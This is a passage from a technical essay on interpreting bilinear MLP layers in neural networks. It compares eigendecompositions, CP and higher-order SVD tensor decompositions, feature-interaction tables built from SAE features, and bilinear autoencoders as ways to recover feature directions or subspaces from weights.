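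This cause of mixing has the most direct support from a trained language model. The subtraction changed only the output direction, not the weights, yet the eigenvectors went from general grammar to contexts involving swimming or water. The evidence is limited to a preliminary look at a one-layer model.

An output direction can combine several classes and still have a coherent meaning. In the longer paper, Pearce and colleagues obtained output directions by decomposing a digit classifier's whole bilinear tensor, instead of using one direction per digit. The most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly the 5. The next distinguished digits by the orientation of their top stroke. These directions mix concepts only if the concepts are taken to be digits rather than strokes. Pearce and colleagues found the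 directions somewhat meaningful, though a single digit sometimes dominated them, and judged the results no easier to interpret than those for individual digits.

If an SAE feature in the middle layers of a language model is polysemantic, its interaction matrix also mixes concepts. This may be why two eigenvectors approximated the features of briefly trained SAEs so poorly, but Pearce and colleagues did not report whether those features combined more concepts. Eigenvectors can mix concepts even when the output feature has a clear meaning. For example, the two main eigenvectors of the not-good feature each combine negation with sentiment.

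## Decompositions that may separate the concepts

An interaction matrix doesn't determine which directions produced it. The function 2(f·x)² + (g·x)², with f and g 60° apart, equals infinitely many other sums of two squares, and the eigendecomposition gives the one whose directions are perpendicular. Recovering f and g requires extra information, which can come from the layer's other outputs, assumptions about what features look like, or the model's activations. Researchers can also interpret small subspaces instead of single directions.

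### Comparing two outputs

Suppose a second output uses the same two features with different strengths. With f at 0° and g at 60°, let

Q₁ = 2ffᵀ + ggᵀ and Q₂ = ffᵀ + 3ggᵀ.

The eigenvectors of Q₁ lie at 15° and 105°, and those of Q₂ at about 50° and 140°, so neither matrix recovers both features. The product Q₁Q₂⁻¹, which has rows (2, −0.96) and (0, 0.33), has exactly f and g as its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 2 and 1/3. They can be 60° apart because the product isn't symmetric, so its eigenvectors don't have to be perpendicular.

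To see why this works, let F be the matrix with columns f and g. Then Q₁ = FD₁Fᵀ and Q₂ = FD₂Fᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the strengths. It follows that

Q₁Q₂⁻¹ = FD₁D₂⁻¹F⁻¹.

The overlap between f and g, which rotated the eigenvectors of each matrix, cancels out, leaving only the ratio of each feature's strengths in the two outputs, which is 2/1 for f and 1/3 for g.

The ratios must differ, because if Q₂ were twice Q₁, both ratios would be ½ and every direction would be an eigenvector. The features must also be linearly independent, which rules out three features in a plane. If there are fewer features than dimensions, Q₂ has no inverse, but the pseudoinverse replaces it.

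In a trained layer, the least important part of Q₂'s spectrum would dominate the product, because an eigenvalue of 0.01 in the tail becomes 100 in the inverse. Researchers would have to truncate both matrices first.

The method also assumes that each feature contributes only through its own square, not through products with other features. Suppose f and g are perpendicular, the first output computes their AND with Q₁ = fgᵀ + gfᵀ, and the second output has Q₂ = 2ffᵀ + ggᵀ. The eigenvectors of Q₁Q₂⁻¹ then lie along f + 0.71g and f − 0.71g, so each one still mixes the two features.

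### CP decomposition and when it is unique

CP decomposition extends this idea to all of a layer's outputs. It writes the bilinear tensor as a sum of terms a ⊗ b ⊗ c, where b and c are input directions and a lists how strongly their product counts towards each output. (The term a ⊗ b ⊗ c is the array of all products of one entry from each vector.) The example needs only two terms, while describing each output by its own eigenvectors would take four squares. The first term uses f for both input directions, with strengths of 2 and 1 for the two outputs, and the second uses g for both, with strengths of 1 and 3.

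A theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a condition under which only one such decomposition exists, apart from the order and scaling of the terms. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number k such that any k of them are linearly independent. If a tensor is a sum of r terms, and k_a, k_b and k_c are the Kruskal ranks of the three sets of vectors, the decomposition is unique when

2r ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c − 2,

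as *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states it. In the example r is 2 and all three Kruskal ranks are 2, so both sides equal 4 and the condition holds. With only one output, k_a would be 1 and the right side would fall to 3.

If the input directions are linearly independent, k_b and k_c both equal r, and the condition reduces to k_a ≥ 2, which means that no two features may affect the outputs in the same proportions. The condition can also hold when there are more features than input dimensions. If the vectors have no special alignment, it allows up to 304 features for a digit classifier with 300 inputs and ten outputs, and up to 767 for a language model layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger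 decompositions may be unique too.

A unique decomposition need not be monosemantic. A layer's weights are already a CP decomposition of its tensor, with one term per hidden unit, whose vectors are w, v and the unit's column of P. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same correspondence for shallow networks with polynomial activations. A digit classifier with 300 hidden units is within the limit of 304, so if its weight vectors have no special alignment, Kruskal's theorem implies that its hidden units give the only CP decomposition of its original tensor into 300 terms or fewer. But a hidden unit doesn't necessarily stand for one concept.

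Symmetrising the tensor changes the result but doesn't solve the problem. Each hidden unit splits into two terms, w ⊗ v and v ⊗ w, which affect the outputs in the same proportions, so k_a is 1 and Kruskal's theorem no longer applies. The AND of two features has the same structure, and one can write it as those two products or as the squares of a sum and a difference. A block term decomposition, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes as a generalisation of CP, could keep such a pair together because each of its terms can contain a small matrix instead of a single product.

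No decomposition of the weights can separate features that training has merged. If training has replaced four separate squares with the square of f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄, the tensor contains only the sum, although the four features are still present in the activations that enter the layer.

CP is also much harder to compute than an eigendecomposition. Finding the smallest number of terms is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and researchers choose the number by rules of thumb. Truncating a matrix's singular value decomposition always gives a best approximation of a given rank, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that some tensors have no best CP approximation. A fitting algorithm can then keep improving the fit with terms that grow without limit and nearly cancel, which would make them very hard to interpret.

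### Higher-order SVD

Pearce and colleagues used a simpler decomposition of the whole tensor, the higher-order singular value decomposition (SVD), which is meant for layers where no output directions are known in advance. They flattened each output's interaction matrix into one long row, stacked the rows, and applied an ordinary SVD. This writes the stacked matrix as a sum of rank-one terms whose left vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are their right vectors. Each term pairs an output direction with an interaction matrix, which they then decomposed into eigenvectors.

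This decomposition requires the output directions to be perpendicular to each other, and also the eigenvectors within each term, so it can't separate features that overlap. In the example with Q₁ and Q₂, the strongest term weights the two outputs by 0.56 and 0.83, and its eigenvectors lie at about 40° and 130°. The other term's eigenvectors lie at about −13° and 77°. The closest eigenvector is 13° away from a feature, although Q₁ and Q₂ are enough to recover both features exactly.

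The method didn't make the digit classifier easier to interpret. Pearce and colleagues expect it to be more useful with more output classes, but also to require more compute. It is useful for finding which combinations of outputs a layer treats alike, but the calculation gives no reason to expect it to find better input directions.

### Assumptions about the features

Neuroscientists who use spike-triggered covariance face the same ambiguity. Suppose a visual neuron sums the squared responses of several subunits, each of which detects a pattern f in one patch of the image. With Gaussian stimuli, the method yields a matrix proportional to the sum of the subunits' matrices ffᵀ, by the same formula that gave the eigenvectors of a digit class. Its eigenvectors span the same subspace as the subunits' patterns, so they show which stimuli matter to the neuron. But the individual eigenvectors may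 not match the individual patterns, and finding those patterns requires a further assumption.

One candidate assumption is that no filter has negative entries. If two subunits of equal strength respond to separate pixels, with filters f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), their matrix is the identity, and any perpendicular pair of directions fits it. Rotating f and g by anything other than a multiple of 90° gives one of them both positive and negative entries, so the assumption leaves only f and g.

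Requiring nonnegative entries works less well when the subunits overlap, because the requirement may not determine them uniquely. For example, if f and g are unit vectors at 0° and 60°, the matrix 2ffᵀ + ggᵀ is also approximately uuᵀ + vvᵀ, where u = (1.5, 0.29) and v = (0, 0.82) have no negative entries either. The requirement would also be wrong for many bilinear layers, since feature directions in language models generally have entries of both signs, as do the edge detectors found in clothing classifiers.

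Sparsity is a more plausible assumption for language models. Pearce and colleagues propose applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor to relax the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular. One version would learn a large dictionary of input directions, shared by all outputs, and write each output's interaction matrix as a combination of a few squares or products of those directions. The directions could overlap, and there would be more evidence for one that many outputs used than for an eigenvector of a single matrix. The method would select the expression with the fewest terms, which favours real features only if the layer itself combines few of them per output.

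As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt at this. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* lists three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability, including the paper that made the proposal, and none of them learns a dictionary from bilinear weights. Nema and colleagues still rely on perpendicular eigenvectors in their later work on bilinear layers.

The closest related method is for other kinds of MLP. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces ROTATE, which learns rotations that split the weights of individual neurons into components it describes as monosemantic. ROTATE works on modern language models and, like the eigendecomposition, needs no activation data. It interprets weights through the model's vocabulary, so it assumes that a component's meaning shows up in the words it relates to. A rotation could resolve the ambiguity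 when several eigenvalues are equal, because it selects among perpendicular directions by a criterion other than eigenvalue size. But it can't turn perpendicular directions into directions 60° apart.

### Reading interactions between known features

If SAEs have already supplied feature directions for a layer's input and output, researchers can skip the search for directions in the weights. Pearce and colleagues rewrite the bilinear tensor in terms of SAE features. For an output feature with interaction matrix Q, the interaction between input features fᵢ and fⱼ is fᵢᵀQfⱼ. When the input is a sum of features with strengths zᵢ, the output along that direction is

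Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ fᵢᵀQfⱼ.

The eigenvectors for the AND of two perpendicular features, f and g, mix the two, but this table of interactions shows their relationship clearly. Each feature's interaction with itself is 0, and their interaction with each other is 1. Pearce and colleagues found their negated-sentiment circuit using this kind of table. The circuit's strongest interactions stood out because interactions between different features had a standard deviation of only 0.004.

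Overlapping features make the table harder to read. For Q₁ = 2ffᵀ + ggᵀ with f and g 60° apart, the self-interactions are 2.25 and 1.5, and the interaction between f and g is also 1.5. This layer only adds two separate squares, but it looks like a strong conjunction in the table because any input along f also has a component along g. The entries correctly predict the output when both features are present, but they don't show which products the weights compute.

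The tables are also large. A dictionary of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million pairs per output feature, counting self-interactions, while the interaction matrix has only 131,328 independent coefficients. Sparsity makes the tables manageable because few pairs are active at once. If 30 features are active on a token, at most 465 pairs contribute to the output, and researchers can study which pairs contribute most often.

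The calculation leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the true input is x̂ + e, where x̂ is the reconstruction and e the error, the output contains the extra terms 2x̂ᵀQe + eᵀQe. In the experiment on SAE training time, the squared error is typically 15% of the input's squared length, which makes the error 39% as long as the input. This error may have little effect on the layer's output, but the table can't show whether it does.

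This approach brings back the dependence on data that weight-based analysis was meant to avoid. Pearce and colleagues criticise other circuit-finding methods for relying on an input dataset, which could make them unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The interactions they compute are exact once the features are fixed, but a concept that was rare or absent in the SAE's training data has no row in the table. SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features, and so produce different tables for the same weights.

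Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, accept this dependence because, they argue, a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and the weights alone don't specify which parts the model uses. Their method splits a matrix into rank-one components, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and trains them together with a sparse code for the model's activations. Each entry of the code represents a feature in the activations and also switches one weight component on or off. The active components together must reproduce the matrix's output.

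They tested this on one weight matrix in each of three language models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 32 components active per token. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four examples that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different one, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For components from Gemma-2-2B, it chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the same as guessing, for an earlier method that doesn't tie components to activation features.

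Much of this score could come from the sparse code, since the code decides when a component is active. Cao and colleagues therefore also find the feature that each component most affects in a separately trained SAE, and check whether the feature and the component have the same meaning. That check would be useful for eigenvectors too. Their method handles ordinary weight matrices, with one input direction per component. Bilinear tensors would need a version with two input directions per component, which nobody seems to have built.

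### Subspaces as units of meaning

Some concepts have no individual directions to recover, even with several outputs. In modular addition, multiplying the interaction matrix for one answer by the pseudoinverse of the matrix for another, both at the same single frequency, gives a matrix that shifts each wave of that frequency by a fixed amount. A shifted wave is never a multiple of the original here, so none of the waves is an eigenvector. The method that separated f from g finds nothing because the layer uses all phases of the wave equally, and the smallest meaningful unit is the plane that contains them.

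Bilinear autoencoders look for such units in a model's activations. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) presented an early version, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* followed in May 2026. A standard SAE reconstructs an activation vector x, while a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the matrix of all products of two entries of x. Each dictionary item, or latent, is a symmetric matrix Wᵢ with activation zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, and the reconstruction is the sum of all zᵢWᵢ. A latent therefore has a spectrum and eigenvectors, like an output of a bilinear layer.

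For a model of width 1,024, xxᵀ has more than a million entries, but training never has to write them out. Expanding the squared error gives

Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ − 2Σᵢzᵢ² + |x|⁴,

where ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. These values come directly from the weights. Training also penalises latents that are active on too many tokens. The penalty uses the ratio of the sum of absolute activations to the root of the sum of squares, the same ratio whose square gives the effective rank. It ignores scale, so a latent can't lower the penalty just by shrinking all its activations.

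The early version made each latent a single hidden unit, which is a product of two linear measurements, and included an option to order latents by importance. The later version compares three assumptions, or priors, about what a latent may look like. The table shows the results for the language model Qwen 3.5 0.8B.

| Prior | What a latent consists of | Reconstruction | Spectrum of the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
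| Atomic | One square | Worst | One eigenvector by definition |
| Composite | A sparse mixture of squares from a shared pool | Intermediate | Five dimensions capture most latents well |
| Quadratic | An unrestricted mixture from the pool | Best | Close to full rank |

In practice the pool contains products of two measurements, so even an atomic latent can have two nonzero eigenvalues.

The ranking by reconstruction quality was the same across the layers tested. The paper presents this as evidence that many concepts occupy several dimensions, but a more flexible model would reconstruct better in any case. The low rank of composite latents is also partly a result of the autoencoder's sparsity limit. It had 8,192 latents and a pool of 16,384 products, and only 0.1% of the possible connections between them could be nonzero, an average of about 16 per latent. A spectrum concentrated in five dimensions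 has a lower rank than this limit requires, but not dramatically lower.

The examples are more persuasive about what a subspace can represent. In one latent, uses of the word "drug" lie between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. In another, from the early version, the first digits of years lie on an off-centre circle, which no single direction can describe because a circle needs two dimensions. Most of the examples are hand-picked, but the paper also shows a set of latents chosen by index, of which some are mainly linear and others form clusters.

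Individual latents agreed only 15–50% between autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties, while the spaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. This can happen because rotating the whole set of latents, so that each new one is a mixture of the old ones, leaves the reconstruction unchanged for every input, and therefore the reconstruction loss too. Only the sparsity penalty and the restrictions on mixing distinguish one set from another, so changing the penalty can change every latent without changing their span.

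That span is a space of quadratic functions built from thousands of latents, so its stability doesn't show that the small subspace of any one latent is stable. The disagreement was greatest for composite latents, which are meant to capture small subspaces. Replacing directions with subspaces therefore leaves open whether the subspaces themselves are unique.

These autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations. They have no task or class logits and aren't part of the language model's computation, so their results can't show how a bilinear MLP computes its output. The researchers also leave causal tests, which involve removing a latent and measuring the effect on the model, to future work. The algebra still applies to MLPs because an interaction matrix is the same kind of object as a latent, and treating its top few eigenvectors as one subspace requires no retraining.

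The existing digit classifiers could be used to test this directly. Pearce and colleagues compared eigenvectors between training runs only one at a time. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the top two, three or five eigenvectors would show whether these subspaces agree across runs better than individual eigenvectors do, especially where eigenvalues are close together. If they do, the part of each eigenvector that changes from run to run is a poor candidate for a concept, and it would be better to look for concepts in the subspace.
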